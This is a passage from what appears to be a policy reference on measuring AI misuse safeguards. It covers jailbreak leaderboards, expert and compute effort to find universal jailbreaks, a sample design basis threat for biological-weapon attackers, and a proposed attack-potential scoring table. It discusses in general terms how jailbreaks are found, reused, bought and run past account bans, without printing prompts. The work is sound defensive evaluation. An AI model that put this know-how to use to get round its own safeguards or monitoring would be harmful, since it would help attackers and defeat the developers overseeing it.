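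The exclusion matters little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fixed attacks broke cheaply, but it matters a great deal for the other two models, because their lower bound applies only to attackers who try random combinations of fixed techniques. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they left out. *The Cognitive Revolution's Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave acknowledges that this is not the hardest possible test.

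Two tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gave very different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain, but the UK institute had earlier found one for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests. FAR.AI also tested only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, whereas a serious cyberattack would involve long tasks with tools.

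FAR.AI has promised to add new models as they appear. The July edition predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which the security company Gray Swan has tested differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold up against common attacks.

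A success rate can't be converted directly into effort. A rate of 1.4 percent could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that most never work and a few always do. In the second case, an attacker who learns which ones work can reuse them without further searching.

### Hours of expert work

In the UK AI Security Institute's biological tests, the time needed to break a model's safeguards rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, he said, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

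A company could therefore truthfully advertise five hours of resistance for a model that fails in 10 minutes on another subject. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in defences and for which subjects. In data from a public competition, it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks.

It is hard to tell whether the time has kept rising. The institute's later results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for cyberattacks, not biology, and its testers had inside information when they attacked GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure also depends on who did the testing. Nobody has published a series in which the same experts attack successive models under the same conditions.

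Davies himself calls hours a "pretty rough metric". Hours do reflect the human ingenuity missing from FAR.AI's cost formula, but they leave out what the experts learned before the test. OpenAI says that many of its private testers have worked on several launches and developed their techniques over time. Smartcard scores correct for such a head start, but the institute's hours do not, so a newcomer would probably need much longer.

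The hours a person spends on an attack also do not measure how much computing it used. An expert who spends an hour setting up an automated search and leaves it running for a week may use far more resources than one who works by hand for a day.

### Computing time

OpenAI used several automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The searches used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips or the equivalent.

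OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take the model hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely damaged the model's abilities. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10 percent of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The share of tasks solved is more informative than a count of harmful answers because it shows how much useful help the attacker would get. FAR.AI did not directly check whether the answers its attacks produced were accurate.

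The 700,000 hours are all the computing time OpenAI used in its search, so they don't show how much it took to find that jailbreak. An attacker might need less. The UK institute's specialists, who had inside information, often found other jailbreaks within hours.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measures an attacker's effort in computation. This unit does not depend on what companies charge for access or what experts earn, but as chips get cheaper, more attackers can afford the same amount of computing. The unit also does not reflect an important difference between developers and outsiders. OpenAI can search its own model for as long as it likes, while an outsider who sent the same number of requests would risk being noticed and banned.

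### How long the attacker will keep trying

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case, which describes a hypothetical developer, to connect the results of such tests to the risk of misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The developer first gives a red team a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. For each tester, it plots a curve of the total number of requests answered against hours worked. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as one from a model without safeguards. Unlike the time to the first jailbreak, the curve shows whether the work gets easier. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours, for example, the curve rises steeply from then on.

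When testers get caught, the developer adds time to their totals instead of banning them, because a ban would interrupt the search. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The method therefore counts the time attackers would lose to bans, which FAR.AI's formula omits.

The developer then asks experts how long novices would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time with no AI model or with an unprotected one. In this calculation, the safeguards only add time. If a novice could make some amount of progress in one month with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes two months, the same progress takes three months.

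The following numbers are invented. Suppose that novices fall into three groups according to when they give up, and that after two months of searching they have a jailbreak that works on every request:

| Gives up after | Share of novices | Chance of success with no AI model | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
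| 12 months | 5% | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| **Average** | | **0.75%** | **5.9%** | **2.3%** |

Novices who give up after three months have only one month left for useful work, so their chance of success falls to 2 percent, the same as for one month with an unprotected model. Those who persist for a year have ten months left, which gives them a 36 percent chance under the table's assumptions.

The uplift is the difference from the "no AI model" column. It is 5.15 percentage points for the unprotected model and 1.55 for the protected one. With 20 attempts a year, the unprotected model would cause about one additional success a year, and the protected model about one every three years. Clymer and colleagues would multiply this by the expected damage of each success and compare the result with a limit set in advance. (Their printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for the unprotected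 model, apparently by mistake.)

In this example the safeguards stop most novices, but the 5 percent who persist for a year account for more than three quarters of the remaining successes. If they made up 10 percent, with correspondingly fewer in the first group, the uplift from the protected model would almost double. The result therefore depends heavily on the experts' estimate of this group's size, which they have few past cases to base on.

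Clymer and colleagues also simulate a published jailbreak, which would remove the two-month delay for everyone and eventually raise the risk to that of the unprotected model. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to use the answers. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore be fast enough. This reasoning fails for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, and the researchers leave those cases unresolved.

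The researchers describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It assumes, for instance, that an AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that novices ask the same questions in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. A developer that does so at every step, however, may restrict a model that is safe enough.

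## What a design basis threat for AI misuse safeguards would contain

In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer tests its safeguards against a novice it has described itself. In nuclear security, the government writes that description, called a design basis threat (DBT), and the operator has to accept it. No DBT of this kind appears to have been published for AI misuse safeguards. The closest AI documents either describe people who want to steal a model or come from a company that chose for itself which attackers to consider.

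### Attackers who steal the model

The best-known attacker scale in AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The scale has five "operational capacity" categories, ordered from weakest to strongest: amateurs, lone professionals, criminal syndicates and insiders, ordinary operations by states with strong cyber forces, and those states' top-priority operations. By definition, attackers in each category can do everything that attackers in the weaker categories can.

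RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It used the experts' opinions to rate how feasible each method was for each of five categories of attacker, then defined five matching security levels. For example, eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest categories but feasible for states, so only the top levels need defences against them. A DBT follows the same order, from the attacker to the possible attacks and then to the defences.

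*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level. It describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack. The standard is mainly meant for a company that has almost fully automated its AI research, and it would isolate the company's most sensitive network from the outside world. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at about level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not stronger attackers.

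Both specifications concern theft. RAND explicitly leaves out misuse through normal access, and the draft standard protects what a company holds internally. Unlike a thief, someone who misuses a model doesn't have to break in and can start by opening an account.

RAND's single scale would also fit misuse badly. Getting help with a biological weapon takes some skill at manipulating AI models and some knowledge of biology, and a person can have either without the other. A specification for misuse therefore needs a separate entry for each.

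### The attackers Anthropic planned for

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. They consist of security measures that protect the model's weights from theft by non-state actors, and deployment safeguards that deal mainly with universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the attackers behind the second part as individuals or groups with a basic scientific or technical education who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects them to need weeks or months of help and to ask dozens of questions, so they would want a universal jailbreak that does not make the answers worse. It is most worried about attackers copying a jailbreak that someone else has published. It thinks they are unlikely to develop their own jailbreak, misuse the exemptions it grants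 to vetted customers, or steal the model weights.

Anthropic provisionally leaves attackers who need only a short exchange with the model out of its main analysis. It admits it is unsure how common they would be, since a novice might get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. It also offers less protection against unfamiliar routes to a weapon. Anthropic gives reasons for these choices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks governments to do, including that stricter requirements could cost too much for the benefit they bring. Anthropic makes this decision itself, whereas a regulator made it in the reactor dispute, where affordability was also at issue.

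This description does not include states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might substantially help extremists, but not states, to make biological weapons.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Its February 2026 announcement, as reposted by MarketNews, still said the ASL-3 deployment standard was mainly about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is organized around a safety roadmap and risk reports and puts its notes on the safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 report therefore shows which attackers Anthropic designed its safeguards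 for then, but a regulator could not assume the list is still current.

For cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that threat models specify the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable different attackers are, and which intentions are in scope. These could serve as the headings of a DBT, but each company would still decide for itself what to put under them.

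### Two studies with a nuclear connection

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, compares seven American security regimes, including the one for nuclear plants. It takes three measures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): licences that the regulator can suspend or revoke, compulsory reports of security incidents, and inspections aimed at operators with repeated or serious problems. It also points to the NRC's cost analyses and requests for public comment. The study does not discuss the DBT.

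The omission matters for one of the study's proposals, which would require developers of high-risk models to keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" from stealing or altering the weights, and would have government specialists test the defences. An inspector would need to know how sophisticated those attackers are. The study refers to RAND's security levels for guidance, which helps with theft. The proposed regime is also meant to prevent misuse, but it has no comparable description of the people who might misuse a model.

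In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) examine how AI could help somebody attack a nuclear site. The nuclear experts and AI developers they consulted expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning the attack, because a model can quickly combine large amounts of scattered public information. The paper does not mention the DBT either, although a regulator could use one to record the help attackers get from AI.

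Lackner and Kara warn nuclear regulators that a fixed checklist cannot keep up with AI. They also want AI developers and nuclear operators to share responsibility, because developers cannot block every dangerous use. For the same reasons, a design basis threat for misuse safeguards should include the AI tools that attackers already have and specify who is responsible for dealing with the attackers it leaves out.

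### A sample specification

The DBT below is an invented illustration. It is for an AI service whose model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the safeguards would have to defeat both attackers:

| | Lone novice | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | Five, working together |
| Accounts | 20 over the whole attempt | 200 over the whole attempt |
| Scientific skill | Basic science education, no laboratory experience | One trained biologist with no weapons experience |
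| Jailbreaking skill | Can follow published instructions | One person as good as the winners of public jailbreaking contests |
| Money | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Time | Six months | One year |
| Inside help | None | An employee who describes the safeguards but does not tamper with them |
| AI assistance | Any model available to the public on the day of the test | The same, plus software that searches for jailbreaks |
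| Safeguards fail if the attacker gets | Detailed, correct answers to more than half of a secret list of questions | Detailed, correct answers to any three of the hardest questions |

The novice's budget is Clymer and colleagues' upper limit, and the novice's education and long timescale follow Anthropic's 2025 report. The other values are guesses that a real authority would replace after studying intelligence reports. The group's employee would give it roughly the kind of knowledge that the UK AI Security Institute's testers had when they attacked GPT-5.6 Sol.

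The last row gives the harm that the safeguards have to prevent. The novice needs answers to many questions, much as saboteurs at a nuclear plant must disable a complete target set. The group needs only a few answers because it already has a biologist. Including the group covers the short exchanges that Anthropic left out of its main analysis.

Some of the entries affect one another. For example, money can buy skill. Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. At that rate, the novice's $30,000 would pay for more than 57 hours. A criminal seller might charge a very different price,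 and newer safeguards may take longer to break. Either way, the specification has to state whether the novice may buy a jailbreak. This one allows it because jailbreaks may well be for sale, and Anthropic pays companies to watch black markets for them.

The sample leaves out state weapons programmes, thieves who copy the model, and people who use a different model that has no safeguards. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces would be responsible for countering the state programmes, and the developer's security team for stopping the thieves. Responsibility for people who use an unprotected model is harder to assign, since the developer of the protected one can do nothing about them. A government could take it on by deciding which models companies may release.

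### Who would set it and what would stay secret

A government body with access to intelligence should set the level. It would follow the IAEA's procedure of writing down the threat first and then adjusting it for cost. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Mitch and colleagues propose renaming and making a regulator. Developers know a great deal about jailbreaks, so the regulator should ask for their comments but make the final decision itself.

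An AI service also has users in many countries, unlike a nuclear plant, which is regulated by one government. If every country wrote its own DBT, a developer would in practice have to meet the strictest one or offer different safeguards in different countries. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a shared specification, much as Common Criteria countries recognize one another's certificates.

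The public version could describe the attackers' skills, money, time and inside help, and list which attackers are excluded and why. The number of accounts, the list of questions and the known jailbreaking techniques would stay secret.

This would make more of the specification public than the NRC does. But attackers can learn much of what they need by trying attacks on the AI service, so hiding the budget in the DBT would protect little. The number of accounts is more sensitive because attackers could get some idea from it of how large a network the developer's monitoring can recognize.

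### How a test team would play the part

The test team should have the means listed in the specification and no others. People with a basic science education would play the novice, and nobody would tell them whether the model's answers were correct, because a real novice may not notice that an answer is wrong. Testers in Anthropic's public challenge did get such feedback, and needed at least 40 rounds of it to answer the sixth question. The team playing the group would include a biologist and a skilled jailbreaker, and would receive a description of the safeguards.

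Both teams should attack the real service under its normal rules. If the developer bans an account, the team loses it and the test's timer keeps running. The staff who review suspicious accounts should not know that a test is under way, unlike guards at nuclear plants, who know when to expect an exercise. A few managers would have to know, so that they could stop a false alarm from reaching the police. The authority would also have to vet the testers, because a team that succeeds ends up with dangerous information.

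A test that lasts six months or a year would be expensive, but it has a precedent. Mitch and colleagues describe a US government team that spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate real attackers.

The study gives a good reason not to let developers certify themselves. The US Department of Defense once allowed its contractors to declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of these contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place.

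### When to revise it

The authority could review the public description once a year, at the short end of the range the IAEA suggests. The secret part would need to change faster. A newly published universal jailbreak, a model that is much better at biology, or evidence of a real attempt at misuse should prompt a review within weeks. The entry for AI assistance would not need rewriting, because it covers whatever models are public on the day of the test.

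Without a deadline, an agency may never conduct a review. Mitch and colleagues cite a finding that the US Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

The authority would also have to choose a baseline for uplift. Anthropic's 2025 report counts the harm that AI adds compared with the tools attackers had in 2023. A fixed year keeps the requirement from weakening whenever another company releases a poorly protected model. But over time it would force developers to block more and more information that anyone can get elsewhere, so the authority should review the baseline year when it reviews the attacker descriptions.

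### Many attackers at once

Most nuclear plants will never face an armed assault, but a popular AI service may face many attackers on the same day. A safeguard that almost always defeats the specified attacker could therefore still fail. If 1,000 novices try in a year, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. RAND makes a similar point about its own ratings, which describe the chance that a single operation succeeds.

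In reality the attempts are not independent, because one person can publish a jailbreak that others then use. Attackers can also practise, since someone who fails to jailbreak a model may lose only an account. Someone who attacks a nuclear plant risks death or prison and will rarely get a second try.

The best reply is to include many attackers in the specification, which could require the safeguards to withstand 1,000 novices a year who share everything they discover. That number would be hard to estimate, but the scenario is close to the one Anthropic already worries about most, a published jailbreak. The test team should also be allowed to retry after failing, for as long as the specification permits.

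Nuclear plants hold too few security exercises to measure how often their defenses would fail. An AI developer can run thousands of automated attacks and estimate how often its safeguards fail against known techniques, although it would still need people to look for new techniques.

### Monitoring and bans

Another objection is that a DBT would be too strict. Guards at a nuclear plant may have only minutes to stop an attack, while an AI developer can watch an account for weeks, ban it, and fix a weakness for all users at once. It may not matter much if a few harmful answers get through first. Anthropic interprets its own standard this way, arguing that the standard would not require monitoring and rapid repairs if the defences were expected never to fail.

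Defenders can meet a DBT even if attackers get past the fence, as long as the defenders stop them before they cause the specified harm. For an AI service, this would mean noticing a jailbreak and repairing the safeguards before the attacker gets enough help to cause that harm.

Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days. Suppose its monitoring takes two weeks to notice a new jailbreak and the repair takes another ten days. The novice then gets 24 days of help, which may be too little for a project that needs months. The group in the sample could get its three answers on the first day, so the safeguards would have to block it from the start.

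Bans are also weaker than arrests. A banned user can open another account or switch to a competitor that doesn't know about the ban. The specification's limit on accounts covers the first problem. AI companies could reduce the second by sharing information about attackers, and Mitch and colleagues recommend that they share more threat information.

### Too little evidence to set the level

The NRC's staff studied hundreds of terrorist attacks before choosing the number of attackers. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and Anthropic says nobody can yet quantify the risk from real-world statistics. Any official specification might therefore look as arbitrary as the sample one.

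However, developers already have to choose which attackers to plan for with the same lack of evidence. A DBT would make that choice explicit and assign it to somebody who doesn't sell the model. The IAEA also tells officials to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, so a DBT can be written without past attacks to draw on. But the lack of past attacks leaves a wide range of defensible values. The authority could reasonably assume the novice has a budget of $10,000 or $100,000, and the same safeguards might pass at one level and fail at the other. It could at least publish the results for several budgets.

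### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers can also avoid a well-protected service by using a less protected one. A common DBT would help, because every company offering a sufficiently capable model would have to defend against the same threat. The NRC likewise applies one DBT for sabotage to every power reactor, so attackers should not find an easy target among them.

The same solution would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lackner and Kara point out that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on these models. If the novice has the means to do so, the model fails the specification. The authority would then have to decide whether companies may release such a model. If it allows the release, safeguards on other services can deny the novice only the help that the open model can't provide.

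## Scoring attacks on AI safeguards with an attack potential table

Once a regulator has described the attackers that safeguards against misuse must stop, it still has to judge whether those attackers are capable of a particular jailbreak. An attack potential score could help, but nobody appears to have published a scoring table for jailbreaks. Standards bodies have started developing one for attacks on image recognition.

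### What the standards bodies are working on

The planned standard is ISO/IEC 25959. The British Standards Institution's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, which invites comments on the proposal, explains why laboratories need it. They have to search public sources for known attacks, and about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a software flaw. An adversarial attack alters an input so that a model misreads it, such as a sticker on a stop sign that can make a car read it as a speed limit sign. A laboratory with a few months for a basic evaluation cannot study thousands of papers, but with a suitable table it could quickly discard the attacks that are too hard for the level it is testing.

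The general Common Criteria table is little help because it contains nothing specific to deep learning. The proposal would restate its factors in terms researchers use, such as GPU time and the number of queries to the model. Knowledge of the target would depend on whether the attacker sees only the model's answers (a "black box") or also knows its design and training data (a "white box").

The project is at an early stage. It was a working draft in March 2026, according to the *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that revises the Common Criteria standards. The group was still asking experts for more attack scenarios that spring, according to its *Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026). In a related project, ISO/IEC 26160, the group plans to add AI-specific notes to the existing evaluation steps, according to ISO. It is also studying whether the "target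 of evaluation", which assumes a product on the customer's own premises, makes sense for cloud services and AI.

ISO/IEC 25959 is mainly for image recognition, although its scope allows other uses. Adapting it to jailbreaks would take more than new examples, because someone who jailbreaks a model needs a correct and useful answer, whereas an attack on a car's camera succeeds if it produces a wrong one.

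Germany's BSI has also written about attacks on AI, but it does not appear to have published a points table for jailbreaks. Its *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) concluded that adaptive attackers may get around any single published defence, so developers should combine several. In January 2025 the agency submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), a guideline for cars, to a United Nations group on vehicle rules. It has also advised companies on protecting language models. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the recommended measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee immunity.

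Researchers who study cars have come closest to using the method on AI. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) rates published attacks on car cameras with the five factors, but adapts two. It derives the attacker's knowledge from the black-box or white-box assumption in each study, and replaces the window of opportunity with the distance from which the attack works. *RMF* (2024), which measures attacks on machine learning in self-driving cars, concludes that no single value can represent the attacker's effort and reports four values instead. A single point total for a jailbreak may have the same limitation.

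### The five factors for a jailbreak

The following translation is this reference's own illustration:

| Common Criteria factor | What testers would measure | How the levels might look |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours of work | 8 hours count as a day, 40 as a week |
| Expertise: subject | Knowledge of biology, hacking or another field | Layman, proficient or expert |
| Expertise: jailbreaking | Skill at manipulating AI models | A layman pastes a ready-made prompt, a proficient person adjusts a known technique, an expert invents one |
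| Knowledge of the target | What the attacker knows about the classifiers | Public: the developer's documentation. Restricted: details shared under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive: the monitor's instructions and reasoning. Critical: the classifier's weights |
| Window of opportunity | Requests and accounts used before a ban | Easy: under 10 accounts. Moderate: under 100. Difficult: 100 or more |
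| Equipment | Computing power and AI agents | Standard: a computer and any public AI agent. Specialised: hundreds of rented machines. Bespoke: search software that nobody sells |

Subject knowledge and jailbreaking skill have separate rows, as in the sample specification. In the general table, needing a second expert from another field adds only 2 points, so testers should report the two scores separately and combine them only for the total. They should also be careful about awarding points for subject knowledge, since the jailbroken model may supply most of it. The attacker needs only enough knowledge to ask sensible questions and recognize bad answers.

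Using a published jailbreak can still take skill. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques for FAR.AI's leaderboard instead of copying prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the popular ones. Under ENISA's definitions, someone who can turn a newly published paper into a working attack is an expert, while someone who follows detailed instructions is only proficient. So a jailbreak published only as a general description should keep more of its points than one published with a ready-to-use prompt.

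Evaluators can use the knowledge factor to account for testers' privileged access when scoring their results. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could read the monitor's reasoning. If a real attacker would have to steal that information, the general table adds 7 points. Evaluators could also estimate how long the attack would take without it and use the lower of the two totals, as smartcard evaluators do for open samples.

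The window of opportunity matters more for an AI service than for most certified products. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) points out that some attacks take a long time to prepare but need only brief access to the target. Someone who buys a smartcard can practise on it in private, but an attacker on a hosted model usually has to practise on the developer's servers, where each failed attempt may attract attention.

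### Two published results, scored

These scores are illustrations too. The first is for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found by trying random combinations of known techniques. The second is for the universal jailbreak of a model's biological safeguards that took the UK institute's expert more than seven hours. Both scores use the general table and assume that the attackers have the same tools and experience as the testers.

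| Factor | Grok 4.5 jailbreak | Biology jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 0 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Jailbreaking expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **6** |

Timm and colleagues do not say how long the Grok 4.5 jailbreak took. But 63 of their 1,000 random combinations worked, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average. The team tested three models with 1,500 combinations each in about a week, so 16 attempts should take well under a day.

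Both safeguards would fail at every Common Criteria level, since even the lowest requires 10 points. The general table also doesn't show most of the progress that the UK institute measured. The institute's expert needed 10 minutes for an earlier model and seven hours for this one, but both score zero for elapsed time. The scores would differ only by about 3 points for expertise, because the earlier jailbreak relied on a public weakness.

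An attack that needs an expert, public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access reaches 10 points only if it takes more than two weeks. The most successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge took about 50 hours. An expert attack of that length would score only 2 points for time and 8 in total. A table for jailbreaks would need finer time steps for attacks that take less than a week.

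Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get no score because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. FAR.AI tried mostly public techniques, which roughly resembles the survey of publicly known weaknesses at AVA_VAN.1. Passing such a test would be little evidence of how the models would fare against the more thorough searches at higher levels.

### The same jailbreak under other assumptions

Someone who wanted to give the biological safeguards more credit could defend a much higher score:

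| Factor | First score | Second score | Argument for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | An outsider would first need up to a month to learn what the institute's expert already knew |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | A biologist has to check whether the answers are correct |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 | The developer may have told the tester about its safeguards in confidence |
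| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | The developer bans accounts, so a real attacker would need dozens |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | An ordinary computer is enough |
| **Total** | **6** | **19** | |

The safeguards now pass at AVA_VAN.3 and miss AVA_VAN.4 by one point, although nothing about the jailbreak or the model has changed.

Smartcard scores already correct for a laboratory's head start, which supports adding points for the expert's head start. Those points alone would raise the total to 10, just enough for AVA_VAN.2. The argument for adding points for banned accounts is weaker because attack potential measures the minimum effort, and an attacker might find the jailbreak before the first ban. The points for confidential information depend on a fact that the institute could report.

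Scores for attacks on cars are sensitive in the same way. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes a similar table in which the middle bands are 5 and 6 points wide. Publishing an attack can change the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and a different attacker profile can change the points for window of opportunity by up to 10. Smartcard laboratories have example scores to compare with and a certification body to settle disputes. AI testers would need both before anyone could rely on the difference between scores of 6 and 19.

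### Finding a jailbreak and copying it

In the smartcard table, with the number of accounts in place of the number of cards, the scores would be:

| Factor | Grok 4.5: identification | Grok 4.5: exploitation | Biology, first score: identification | Biology, first score: exploitation | Biology, second score: identification | Biology, second score: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
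| Expertise | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **7** | **2** | **15** | **2** |

The sums are 6, 9 and 17, and only the last reaches the smartcard minimum of 16. The disagreement about the biology jailbreak is only about how hard it was to find. In every case, a layman could use the finished prompt within an hour, and the 2 points for exploitation are for needing a computer.

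But it isn't obvious when a copied jailbreak has succeeded. In the table, success means getting the first harmful answer, though a novice building a weapon might need weeks of help. If a layman had to use the jailbreak for up to a month and went through 20 accounts, exploitation would score 6 points for time, 2 for accounts and 2 for equipment, or 10 in total. The additional 8 points, for time and accounts, depend on how much help the attacker needs and how quickly the developer bans accounts.

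The exploitation score is therefore the better measure of monitoring and bans, and a regulator worried about published jailbreaks could set a separate minimum for it. Smartcard evaluators often estimate this score instead of repeating the whole attack, but an AI tester could easily measure it by giving the prompt to a layman and timing how long the attack takes.

### Agents that save time and skill

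The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol equal about 80 GPUs running for a year or about 4,200 running for a week. The amount of computation is the same, but the general table gives 19 points for a year and 1 for a week. Even if the larger cluster counted as bespoke equipment and the smaller one as specialised, that would close only 3 points of the 18-point gap. Teams of AI agents create the same problem, because a thousand agents can try in an hour what would take one agent six weeks.

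The remedy is for testers to add up the hours of all the people and, separately, the hours and cost of all the agents. They would use calendar time only to judge whether the attacker finishes before the developer repairs the weakness. Someone would still have to decide how many points an agent-hour is worth, and that number would change as agents improve. Parallel attacks on a hosted model also tend to need more accounts, which a developer may notice, so a higher score for window of opportunity should offset part of the lost time score.

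A more serious problem with the expertise score is that AI can supply expertise the attacker lacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, including to people without special expertise. In the same research organization's previous study, people with AI tools had almost never succeeded at the harder challenges.

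Those results are about hacking, but agents may also become skilled at jailbreaking. The UK institute has already automated a search for universal jailbreaks. If a publicly available agent could do for a layman what the institute's biology expert did, the first general score would fall from 6 to 0 and the second from 19 to 11. The agent would add no points for equipment, because anyone could get it. ENISA expects the scores for expertise and equipment to be roughly consistent because complicated tools need experienced operators, but that reason doesn't apply when an agent operates the tools itself.

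Testers could deal with this by having laymen attempt the attack with the best public agents available at the time. They would have to repeat the test when better agents appeared. *Graph of Effort* (2025) suggests a way to organize such reviews. For each step of an attack, it estimates how much effort it would take an attacker to use AI, starting with whether a ready-made tool exists. It avoids labels such as "low" and "high", which people interpret differently. But it assumes an attacker who knows AI well, so testers could find out what laymen can do only by testing them.

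### Jailbreaks that work some of the time

Jailbreaks and smartcard attacks may both work on one attempt and fail on the next. ENISA notes that an attack that works once in 100 attempts may still be dangerous, depending on how people use the card.

Testers can use a jailbreak's success rate to estimate how many requests and accounts an attack needs, much as smartcard evaluators count the cards an attack uses. If a jailbreak works on 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Even a high success rate may be too low for a long task. If a cyberattack needs 50 useful answers in a row, and each request has a 98 percent chance of getting one, the attack would succeed only 36 percent of the time without retries.

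This conversion fails if the jailbreak always works on some requests and never on others, because repeating a request that always fails does not help. Testers should therefore report the rate for each request as well as the average. The estimated cost also depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. Timm and colleagues varied the number of requests an attacker uses to confirm a jailbreak from 21 to 441, and the estimated cost rose roughly in proportion.

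### Safeguards that change after the test

An AI developer can sometimes repair a weakness within hours. The smartcard method's rules for impractical attacks are a useful precedent for this. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week useless. But if the card holds a key that works across the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile.

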